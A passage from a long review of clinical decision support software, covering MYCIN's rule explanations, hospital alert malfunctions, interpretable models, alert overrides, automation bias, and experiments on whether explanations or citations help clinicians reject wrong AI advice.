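Dismissing the alert could therefore be a mistake. *Trimethoprim use for urinary tract infection and risk of adverse outcomes*, a study of older patients, found that the odds of acute kidney injury in the two weeks after starting treatment were 1.72 times as high with trimethoprim as with amoxicillin, and the odds of high potassium were 2.27 times as high. Some of those kidney injuries may have been pseudo-AKI, if doctors diagnosed them from creatinine, but high potassium is dangerous in itself. A careful clinician would check the potassium and perhaps measure cystatin C, a blood marker that does not depend on secretion. The trace helps the clinician quickly see what to investigate, though it can't settle the diagnosis.

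### MYCIN's WHY and HOW

The idea that medical software should display its reasoning is about fifty years old. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised doctors on serious infections by working through several hundred if-then rules and asking for facts as it needed them. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes two commands that let the doctor question the program.

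In their example, the program prompts the doctor to say whether a patient caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY, the program prints the rule it is testing, listing the clauses already established (the organism's stain, shape and use of oxygen) and the one still needed. Under this rule, if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the organism probably belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae, with a certainty of 0.8. If the doctor types WHY again, the program moves up a level and shows what it would use the family for.

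HOW traces the reasoning in the other direction, and every chain ends in something a person typed. When the doctor asks how the program established the organism's use of oxygen, it shows the rule responsible. When the doctor asks about the stain, it shows that the doctor supplied that fact in answer to question 11.

MYCIN could also explain why it had not reached a particular conclusion. It kept a tree of every goal it pursued, which recorded whether each rule had succeeded or failed and, if it failed, at which clause. Hospital alert systems rarely give the clinician a similar record when a rule does not fire.

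### A rule without its reasons

The first serious criticism of this kind of display came from inside the project. William Clancey wanted to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students and found that they explained very little. One example in his 1983 paper, which he later edited as *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, is a rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The program could display the rule but not the reason for it, because nobody had entered the fact that the drug is deposited in growing bones and discolours permanent teeth.

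Doctors need to know the reason for a rule when a case is unusual. If they know that the harm is stained teeth, they can weigh it against a life-threatening infection that no other available drug will treat. Otherwise, they have to follow or break the rule without knowing what harm it prevents.

Clancey found other gaps that a reader of the rules would struggle to notice. Some clauses only screened out cases where a rule was assumed not to apply. For example, one rule checked that the patient was over 17 before it considered alcoholism, on the assumption that children are not alcoholics. The certainty numbers looked like probabilities, but they also reflected how important it was to consider a diagnosis when choosing treatment. A rule about protein in spinal fluid divided the results into five bands, each with its own set of numbers. The expert's principle behind it was that low protein suggests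 a viral infection and high protein a bacterial, fungal or tuberculous one. Physicians often could not explain rules that they believed and followed, so careless programming was not the only cause of these gaps.

Similarly, the trace includes KDIGO's threshold of 0.3 but not the reason for choosing it. The usual argument is that hospital patients whose creatinine rises even slightly are more likely to die. A clinician who knows this can see why a rise from blocked secretion might be an exception, and why it is unwise to dismiss a rise merely because it is small.

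### How rules are written now, and what reaches the screen

Hospitals can share clinical rules written in either of two public standards. Arden Syntax, from around 1990, puts each rule in a text file with named slots for the data to fetch, the event that starts the rule, the logic, and the action, which is usually a message. The logic for the first creatinine condition could be as short as `if latest - earliest >= 0.3 then conclude true;`. The file also has slots for the rule's purpose, an explanation and citations, so an author can record what MYCIN's rules left out, though nothing forces the author to do it well.

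Arden rules don't transfer smoothly between hospitals, because every hospital stores creatinine under its own codes and has to fill in the data-fetching part of each rule, between curly brackets. Clinical Quality Language (CQL) is a newer standard that is meant to avoid this by using a common format for health records. People who are not programmers can read it, and software translates it into a form that computers run. A CQL rule still depends on value sets, which are lists of codes that count as, say, "creatinine" or "trimethoprim", and somebody has to keep those lists current. Many hospitals use neither standard and build rules with the tools in their record system.

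All of these formats show the logic to the people who write the rules, but the clinician usually sees only the message. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes a Boston hospital system where reminders appeared as short suggestions on the patient's main screen, while staff edited the rules in a separate part of the software. It is unclear how many hospitals let clinicians open anything like the full creatinine trace.

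An alert's message may not match the rule's logic. An author can type "creatinine rose by 0.3 or more" and later change the rule without changing the text. In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018) classified 68 failures from 14 American sites and needed a category for mismatched alert text. A typed explanation resembles a trace, but the computer did not produce it from the steps it carried out. Developers who describe their rules as transparent should therefore say to whom they are transparent.

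### What a complete trace still leaves out

Even a full trace lists only what the rule received. If the patient's family doctor measured a creatinine of 0.7 last month and the result never reached the hospital, the trace will still show a baseline of 0.9. An old value is easier to catch than a missing one if the trace prints its date.

Missing values can also look like normal ones. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes records of pneumonia patients in which 91% had a recorded heart rate of 0. The 0 meant that the heart rate had not been measured or was assumed to be normal. A clinician could see that "heart rate 0" in a trace was wrong, but could not tell from "heart rate normal" that nobody had taken a pulse. If a language model extracts the inputs from notes, it may also misread them, and the rule would then use the wrong values.

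The trace also cannot list exceptions that the rule's designers might have considered but did not write, such as one for trimethoprim in the creatinine rule. Wright, Ai and colleagues call leaving out an important criterion at the design stage a conceptualization error. Such errors were among the most common causes of failure in their collection, along with mistakes in building a correctly designed rule and new codes that nobody added to existing rules.

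The largest gap is that, in practice, the clinician sees nothing when a rule doesn't fire, and so can't tell whether the rule ran and detected no problem or has stopped working. A computer could in principle produce a trace for a rule that didn't fire, as MYCIN did, but the clinician would have to think to ask for it.

### Readable rules that failed for years

The Boston hospital had a rule that suggested a thyroid test for anyone who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for a year without a recent test. In November 2009, the system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. Reminders continued for patients already on the drug, whose records kept the old code, but not for patients who started it later. The decline was so gradual that nobody noticed until February 2013, when one of the researchers was demonstrating the software and the reminder failed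 to appear. Wright, Hickman and colleagues estimate that 9,774 reminders were missing, or 29% of the expected number, though one patient can generate several.

The rule was readable the whole time. A reader would have found a condition that the patient was taking drug 40, exactly as its author had written it. Reading the rule would not have revealed the fault, which lay in the relation between the rule and another part of the system.

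This prompted the team to plot the daily counts for all 201 active alerts. They found that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had not fired for 850 days, with an estimated 176,708 alerts missing. Someone had apparently edited the wrong rule and added two clauses, on sex and smoking status, without specifying which values should match. Both clauses were always false, so the rule could never fire. The log where staff were meant to record changes had no entry for the edit, and the automatic log was faulty, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to work out what had happened.

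Two other failures at the same hospital produced too many alerts. Users complained about these almost at once, whereas the failures that produced too few alerts lasted for years. After a software upgrade, a healthy two-month-old boy's record displayed reminders for a mammogram and a Pap smear. In the other case, a database fault caused another rule to recommend drugs such as aspirin for 19 days for patients already taking them.

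Four cases from one hospital's in-house system can't establish how common this is. The same paper includes a survey in which 27 of 29 chief medical information officers reported at least one malfunction, but those who had seen one may have been more likely to respond. The later collection of 68 cases also covers commercial systems and includes a failure much like the amiodarone one, in which a rule for monitoring the epilepsy drug carbamazepine missed patients on a newly approved brand. Most of the 68 came to light because users reported them, so failures that users can't see are probably more common than the collection suggests.

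More recent work finds the same weakness in the lists of codes. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases, some with false alerts and some with missed ones. A common cause was a list that included routes that don't carry a drug to the rest of the body, so a rule meant for tablets might fire for a cream.

A rule can also go wrong when its code is correct and unchanged. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 1,500 pop-up alerts at the Mayo Clinic. One warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions did not fit the infection. In April 2023, staff suddenly began overriding it far more often. Technical staff found no logical error and no change to the rule, but the clinic had ended universal masking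 around that time. The rule still gave the same result for the same inputs, but it no longer suited the hospital.

### Challenge at the bedside and challenge by maintainers

Developers who say that rules can be challenged are usually thinking of a clinician with one patient and one alert. That clinician can check the 0.9 and the 1.3, and has information that the rule doesn't use, such as the fact that the patient is taking trimethoprim. But the clinician can act only for this patient, so even a correct dismissal of the alert may leave the rule unchanged for the next patient on the same drug.

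The people who maintain the rules can rewrite a condition for every patient, but they need evidence about many patients to know that something is wrong. This evidence comes from daily alert counts, change logs, and test patients for whom the right answer is known. The Boston hospital had no routine test to check whether editing one rule had broken others. Such a test might have caught the lead-screening fault on the first day.

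The written reasons that Clancey found lacking in MYCIN are most useful to this second group. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he withdrew his earlier view that a justification documents why a rule is correct. He now thought it helps later readers interpret why someone wrote the rule, and so improve it. A maintainer who knows why the creatinine rule's threshold is 0.3 can better decide whether to add an exception for trimethoprim or only a warning.

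The two kinds of challenge depend on each other. Wright, Ai and colleagues found several malfunctions by reading the comments that clinicians at one site typed when they overrode alerts. Maintainers can learn much less from a dismissal without a reason. When an alert fails to fire, clinicians have nothing to dismiss, so the job of finding missed alerts falls almost entirely to the maintainers.

### Should doctors insist on models they can read?

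Readable software includes both hand-written rules and models that a computer learns from data under constraints that keep them simple enough to follow. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use such models, and that it is a mistake to build an opaque model and then explain it with a second one. She also disputes that readability reduces accuracy. She reports that complex and simple methods often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful measurements, and that people who can read a model can find faults in the data and fix them.

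A simple rule also reduces clerical error. Rudin notes that COMPAS needs more than 130 factors. If people mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one error in a form with 130 entries is $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or about 73%. The creatinine rule needs four entries (two values and two times), so the chance at the same error rate is about 4%.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates her proposed policy that nobody should use an opaque model for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no readable model is similarly accurate. This standard is demanding for a risk score but less persuasive for a chart summary, because her evidence on accuracy mainly concerns structured data and no simple rule can condense free-text notes.

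The best-known medical case for readable models comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. As Caruana and colleagues tell it, neural networks were the most accurate method. A less accurate program that learned readable rules produced the surprising rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Using the pattern to send them home would have endangered them.

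The team could have corrected the networks for asthma, but rejected them because it could not tell what else they had learned, and chose a simpler statistical model. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer type of readable model on 14,199 patients from the project. It draws a separate graph for each factor and for a few pairs of factors, then adds up the scores. The asthma pattern appeared again, and an expert could delete or redraw it. The model's AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 and 0.849 for two opaque methods, so readability did not reduce performance here.

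Opponents of a general requirement for readable models think it misunderstands medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked, and surgeons once removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because a persuasive theory recommended it. In the opponents' view, patients' protection comes from testing whether a method works for a stated purpose. Choosing a less accurate model because it is readable means more missed diagnoses, and some writers have called that preference a "lethal prejudice". Opponents can also argue that the model in the asthma case correctly predicted who would die under usual care, and that the mistake was to consider using it to decide who should get that care.

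In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) address the charge of lethal prejudice. One argument in an earlier version of the paper is that clinicians may prefer a readable system to a more accurate opaque one. This has some practical weight, since an accurate system helps nobody if doctors ignore it, but it doesn't show that the preference is wise.

The asthma case is a better answer. If the team had validated a neural network in the usual way, on held-out patients from the same hospitals, the dangerous pattern would have improved its score, because those asthmatic patients had also gone to intensive care. Only a trial that used the network's predictions to send people home would have exposed the error, and some of those people would have had asthma. Reading the interpretable model exposed the error without putting anyone at risk. But the developers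 read it before any clinician used it to treat a patient, so the case is evidence that maintainers can challenge a model, and little evidence about whether clinicians can do so at the bedside.

The Boston failures support Rudin's opponents as much as they support Rudin. The team found the lead-screening fault by plotting how often each alert fired, not by reading the rules, and this method would work just as well for a neural network. They then compared the old and new versions of the rule and identified exactly what had gone wrong from two stray clauses. They could not have done that with a network's weights.

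## Do clinicians catch the errors of rule-based systems?

Prescribing alerts are the best place to look for evidence, because hospitals have used them for decades and researchers have counted clinicians' responses. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks the order against details such as the patient's other drugs, allergies and kidney function, and displays an alert if a rule's conditions are met. The doctor can usually cancel the order or override the alert and go ahead. An override is the closest thing in routine hospital data to a clinician rejecting a rule's finding.

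Clinicians override most of these alerts. An unreviewed preprint, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), pooled studies of drug interaction alerts and put the override rate at 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. If every override were a considered rejection, clinicians would be challenging rules routinely, which would strongly support the developers' claim.

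### Whether the overrides were right

Researchers judge an override by reviewing the chart to decide whether the clinician had good reason to ignore the alert. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90% across studies. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 older studies, in which 29.4% to 100% of overrides were judged appropriate.

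Part of the spread comes from differences between types of alert. The override rates and reviewers' judgements below come from Nanji and colleagues' study of outpatient prescribing between 2009 and 2011, which is included in the 2020 review. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that the overrides the reviewers judged were typical.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Share of all alerts wrongly overridden |
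|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5% |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% | 53% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69% |

Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but the reviewers approved of nearly all the allergy overrides and hardly any of the kidney ones. The override rate alone therefore can't show whether clinicians were right.

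Each research team also wrote its own criteria for judging overrides. Reviewers within a team usually agreed closely, but different teams could reach very different results. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* also covers outpatient interaction alerts from 2009 to 2011, and its reviewers judged 68.2% of overrides appropriate, compared with 12% in the table. They reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often. Of the 158 overrides they judged inappropriate, 34 put patients at risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction, and 26 put them at risk of heart damage.

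### Dismissing an alert without checking it

Clinicians can override an alert appropriately without checking it. Suppose that 90 of every 100 alerts are irrelevant. If a doctor dismisses all 100 unread, reviewers will class 90% of the overrides as appropriate, although the doctor has missed all ten warnings that mattered. A doctor who checks each alert properly will dismiss the same 90 and act on the other ten. To tell these doctors apart, researchers need separate override rates for correct and incorrect alerts, but they rarely have anything close to this. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only three that reported whether overrides were appropriate at all.

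The usual explanation for careless overrides is alert fatigue, in which clinicians stop engaging with alerts because there are too many of them or too few are relevant. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alerts can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also miss the true ones. This explanation is plausible, but researchers have seldom measured alert fatigue. Only one of the 22 reviews defined it in measurable terms, and that review used the number of alerts. Ray and colleagues argue that fatigue would be a stronger explanation if clinicians overrode every type of alert at a similar rate. Rates that differ by type, as in the table, could instead mean that clinicians misjudge which alerts matter. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline,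 but nobody has validated that measure yet.

Many overrides are probably sensible. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a teaching hospital where prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts classed as very severe. Nearly half of the alerts concerned one combination of blood thinners. Pharmacists reviewed some of the overrides and made a recommendation in only 3.2% of them, which suggests that few needed correcting. Prescribers accepted 79.2% of these recommendations, so they would evidently change a prescription if someone had first filtered out the irrelevant warnings.

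Other records show clinicians taking the patient's history into account. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers an alert for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode it 60% of the time for patients who had already taken a drug of this class and about 4% of the time for everyone else (calculated by subtraction). Previous use is a reason to override, though a patient who has taken the drug before may still be harmed by it. The override rate also varied by specialty, from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology.

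Clinicians sometimes override an alert to postpone a decision rather than to reject the advice. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. For 650 of the 742, they chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient". These overrides don't show whether the clinicians ever came back to the decision. Similarly, "will monitor", one of the most common reasons for overriding a drug alert, doesn't show whether the clinician followed up.

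Clinicians' response also depends on how hard an alert is to ignore. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that a hospital's software intercepted 96.91% of the problem prescriptions that triggered mandatory alerts, 54.2% of those that triggered warnings and 0.99% of those that triggered reminders. The three alert types covered different kinds of problem, so the comparison is rough, but it seems unlikely that clinicians considered and rejected 99% of the reminders.

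### Wrong alerts and missing alerts

Experiments can answer the question more directly, because the researchers decide which alerts are wrong. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, gave 120 Australian medical students in their final two years a simulated prescribing system. The students each worked through nine cases, which had a short patient history and three or eight drugs to prescribe, one of them clearly dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist rated one of the dangerous prescriptions potentially lethal, five serious and three significant.

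In a third of the cases the software displayed no alerts, and the students knew this. In another third it correctly flagged the dangerous drug. In the rest it failed to flag the dangerous drug and falsely flagged a safe one. Failing to notice the dangerous drug was an error of omission, and leaving out the safe drug because of the false alert was an error of commission.

| Alerts | Cases with an omission error | Cases with a commission error |
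|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Students followed the false alert in almost two-thirds of cases. They also missed the dangerous drug far more often when the software failed to flag it than when they had no software. Both errors show automation bias with ordinary prescribing alerts. If clinicians at the Boston hospital relied on reminders in the same way, the patients whose amiodarone alerts stopped appearing may have been worse off than if the hospital had never had the rule.

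The students had the means to challenge the software, because each alert gave its reason and they could open a standard drug reference from the alert or the order screen. The researchers told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong, that they should always double-check, and that they should trust the reference if it conflicted with an alert. Some students rejected false alerts because the reference listed no such interaction, but most did not reject them. Longer cases and interruptions had no clear effect on automation bias, so it is hard to blame the result on workload, although the longer cases may not have been much more difficult.

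Doctors dismiss four in five alerts, while the students followed nearly two in three false ones. Both groups were probably responding to alerts based on a general impression of the software, without needing to examine each one. Hospital doctors see many irrelevant alerts and learn to dismiss them, whereas the researchers had told the students that these alerts were highly accurate.

The experiment is limited evidence about practising doctors because the students were inexperienced and their mistakes could not hurt anyone. Later work suggests that experience reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced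 readers rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. For inexperienced readers, it fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The suggestions were not rule-based findings, so the radiologist experiment doesn't directly show how well clinicians catch the errors of rule-based systems.

Automated readings of heart tracings are another example from practice. *Black Box Warning* recounts a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in about a quarter of cases. In 10%, the mistake led to unnecessary treatment.

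None of this makes alerts worthless. In the students' results, correct alerts prevented more omissions than wrong alerts added. If the software gives wrong alerts in a fraction $f$ of cases and correct ones in the rest, the omission rate equals the rate without software when

$$8.3(1-f) + 77.8f = 49.1$$

This gives $f \approx 0.59$, so the students would have missed fewer dangerous drugs with the software unless it was wrong in more than 59% of cases. If omission and commission errors count equally, the threshold falls to about a third. The calculation assumes that people behave the same way as the software improves. This is doubtful, because Lyell and colleagues cite earlier research in which highly accurate automation made people worse at noticing when it failed.

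It has been hard to show that drug interaction alerts benefit patients. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found only eight suitable studies, with 43,413 patients in total. The alerts changed prescribing modestly, but the reduction in the interactions they targeted was small and not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34). This result is consistent with either a useful benefit or some harm.

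### Does seeing the whole formula help?

The students saw a reason for each alert, but not every step of a rule. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) tested whether people catch more mistakes when they can see the full calculation. The 3,800 participants were members of the public recruited on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula.

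All participants saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the formula. The simplest version of the formula used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Another version used eight facts about each apartment.

The researchers included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula priced much too high. Anyone shown the simplest version of the formula could work out that the two extra bathrooms had added $700,000.

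Participants who saw this version were the best at predicting what it would produce, so the display helped them understand it. But they followed it no more closely than other participants did on ordinary apartments, where following it would have improved their estimates. On the odd apartment, people who could see a formula corrected the predicted price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, produced the same result.

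In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they learned about the formula, and seeing it then made no difference to whether they corrected its mistakes. In the fourth, participants who could see the formula once again made smaller corrections than those who couldn't, but the difference essentially disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual mix of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers think that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself, which would explain both results. Whether similar messages could help clinicians may depend on how they are designed.

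These results weaken the argument that a rule trace lets clinicians notice what the rule ignored, such as trimethoprim in the kidney case. People who saw the two-item formula could also have noticed that it ignored bedrooms, but seeing it did not help them correct the price.

But the participants were not clinicians, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say that experts, or people working in medicine, might respond differently. A doctor who knows that trimethoprim raises creatinine has a specific reason to check for the drug, while most people have no training in how an extra bathroom affects an apartment's price. A rule with two comparisons may also be easier to understand than a set of prices and weights. The experiments therefore can't show that a rule trace would make clinicians worse at finding errors, but they show that people can understand how a result was produced and still fail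 to correct it. Developers therefore need to test their displays on clinicians before claiming that visible logic leads them to challenge results.

### The missing comparison

The claim that clinicians can challenge rules more easily than generated text needs a study that compares the two. There appears to be no study from 2025 or 2026 that measured which errors clinicians caught when given rule-based and generated advice on the same cases.

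*Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* comes closest to comparing how easily clinicians can challenge rule-based and language-model advice. It evaluates a language model as an alternative to rule-based alerts, using 91 prescribing errors in 40 written cases. It compares the model alone, a pharmacist alone and a pharmacist with the model. The pharmacist with the model was the most accurate, at 61%, and was 1.5 times as accurate as the pharmacist alone on errors that could cause serious harm. None of the three groups used rule-based alerts, so the results can't show which kind of advice is easier to challenge. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) similarly compares physicians with and without a language model's help.

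In the randomised trial *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts, which the language model issued when it classified something in the record as wrong or harmful. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 91.8% of the outputs definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but judged only 28.4% of the clinicians' decisions to be justified.

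The 19.5% and the roughly 20% of interaction alerts that clinicians don't override measure different things, so their similarity doesn't show that clinicians treat both kinds of software alike. A clinician can follow a paragraph of advice in part, while a drug alert usually offers a choice between cancelling and continuing. The adherence figures also combine the 42 outputs that the panel judged unsafe or inappropriate with the 918 good ones, so they can't show whether clinicians caught the bad advice.

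Generated text could make automation bias worse because it sounds fluent and confident. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

Researchers could test this directly by writing cases like that of the invented kidney patient, some with correct findings and some with wrong ones, and randomly assigning clinicians to see each finding as a generated sentence, as a rule's alert with its full trace, or as the same alert without the trace. If the developers are right, clinicians who see the trace should reject more of the wrong findings without rejecting more of the correct ones. The test needs the alert without a trace because clinicians might trust or distrust a finding just from knowing that a rule produced it.

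## Do explanations and cited sources help clinicians reject wrong AI advice?

Several experiments come close to the missing test. Researchers gave clinicians AI advice, some of it wrong, with an explanation or a cited source, and recorded what the clinicians then decided. The advice came from predictive models and chatbots, not from written rules. But the experiments are still relevant to rule traces and provenance links, because both assume that clinicians who see more of the basis for a finding will be better at rejecting it when it is wrong.

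### Verifying an answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. In their main example, an AI system is asked whether a maze has a path from its entrance to its exit. Someone who sees only "yes" has to trust the system or solve the maze, but if the system also draws the path, they can check that it never crosses a wall, which takes far less effort than finding it. The check doesn't depend on how the system found the path, so the drawing can be useful even if it misrepresents the system's reasoning.

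Most explanations that researchers have tested describe the system's reasoning instead. A program that classes a film review as positive might highlight the phrases that influenced it most, such as praise for the special effects. The highlights can accurately show what influenced the program even when the rest of the review calls the film terrible. Highlighting works well when the question is where Albert Einstein was born and the source is reliable, because the highlighted sentence states the answer.

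Fok and Weld judge explanations by complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. They compiled results for 29 tasks from published studies. The team outperformed both the person and the AI in all five tasks where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people did just as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence score.

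This clean split is open to doubt because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the studies' results were already known. Only one of the 29 tasks, sepsis treatment, was clinical, and explanations did not produce complementary performance there. Later clinical work on human-AI teams in general has not been much more encouraging. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which physicians working with AI did no better than AI alone. In *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals* (2024), explanations improved referral decisions, but the human-AI team still did worse than the AI alone.

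The argument is awkward for developers of rule-based software because even a completely visible formula can fail the test. Fok and Weld count the apartment-price experiment among the failures. Participants could check the formula's addition, but they could not learn from this what the apartment was worth. Similarly, clinicians can use the creatinine trace to verify that the rise meets KDIGO's criterion, but not that the kidneys are injured.

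Fok and Weld also describe a harder maze that is more like diagnosis. It has three exits, and the task is to find the one with the shortest path. A line drawn to one exit proves that a path exists, but not that the paths to the other two are longer. They predict that this explanation would not help, but that showing the shortest path to each exit would. A doctor choosing between diagnoses has the same problem, because evidence that fits one disease may fit another better.

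### Explanations of wrong predictions

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), the largest of the clinical experiments, tested an older type of system that predicts a diagnosis and does not write text. The researchers recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, the participants read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and assessed each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see AI predictions with image-based explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

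A standard model with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy 4.4 percentage points above their unaided level. Systematically biased predictions lowered it to 11.3 points below that level. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives accuracy with the biased predictions as 61.7%, which implies about 73% without AI. When the biased predictions came with explanations, accuracy was 63.9%, which was still about 9 points below the unaided level, and the 2.2-point difference explanations made was not statistically significant.

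Fok and Weld's argument would predict this. If a lung cancer model highlights something outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to distrust it. But a model can highlight the right place and still misread what is there, and then the explanation looks reassuring.

Explanations also seem to add little when the advice is mostly good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and an image showing what had influenced it. The gain from adding the image was not significant.

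Some experiments report that explanations help, but not all of them tested incorrect advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the advice was correct. Under those conditions, anything that makes people more willing to agree will raise accuracy, including an explanation with no useful content. The paper acknowledges that incorrect advice could have different effects.

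In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested correct and misleading explanations in a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations significantly reduced diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. Among students who saw misleading explanations, confidence did not reliably distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. If explanations simply persuaded people, the correct ones should have helped too, though the trial may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Experienced doctors might do better, since novices are the least able to verify a medical explanation.

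### Planted errors in a chatbot's advice

Training doctors to be critical of AI is an obvious remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included critical evaluation of the models' output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional reference sources.

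The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive the original recommendations and the other half to receive versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know each participant's group scored the answers for the range of diagnoses considered, the use of evidence and the proposed next steps.

| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in half the cases | Adjusted difference |
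|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the cases in the second group came with sound advice. If those physicians did as well as the others on the sound cases, their reasoning score on the flawed ones would have been about 62% (twice 73.3, minus 84.9). Also, only about 70% of physicians consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

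Qazi and colleagues conclude that the errors lowered performance by inducing automation bias. They may well be right, but the trial can't establish this because no group worked without ChatGPT. Correct recommendations presumably helped the first group, so the second group would have scored lower even if its members had spotted and ignored every error. The trial does show that physicians scored lower with erroneous advice than with correct advice, despite their training. Testing whether the erroneous advice was worse than no advice would require an unaided baseline, like the one in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment.

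Newer models have replaced GPT-4o, but this matters less here than in most studies of AI accuracy because the researchers planted the errors. The experiment tested the physicians rather than measuring the model's error rate.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

A citation seems more useful than a heatmap for checking an answer, since the reader can open the source and see whether it supports the answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, by Chanda, Wies and colleagues, tested this with physicians working in dermatology. Their system, CORA, searches a library of clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook for passages relevant to a question. It checks whether the passages are sufficient, searches up to two more times if they aren't, and gives the ten best to a language model. The model answers from those passages and lists the ones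 it used.

The study had 46 physicians from 21 countries. Twenty of them had practised for at least ten years since their specialist training. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, the physician first chose an answer alone. The screen then displayed CORA's answer and the cited passages. The physician rated whether each passage contained enough information to support that answer, then kept or changed the original choice. The invitations did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

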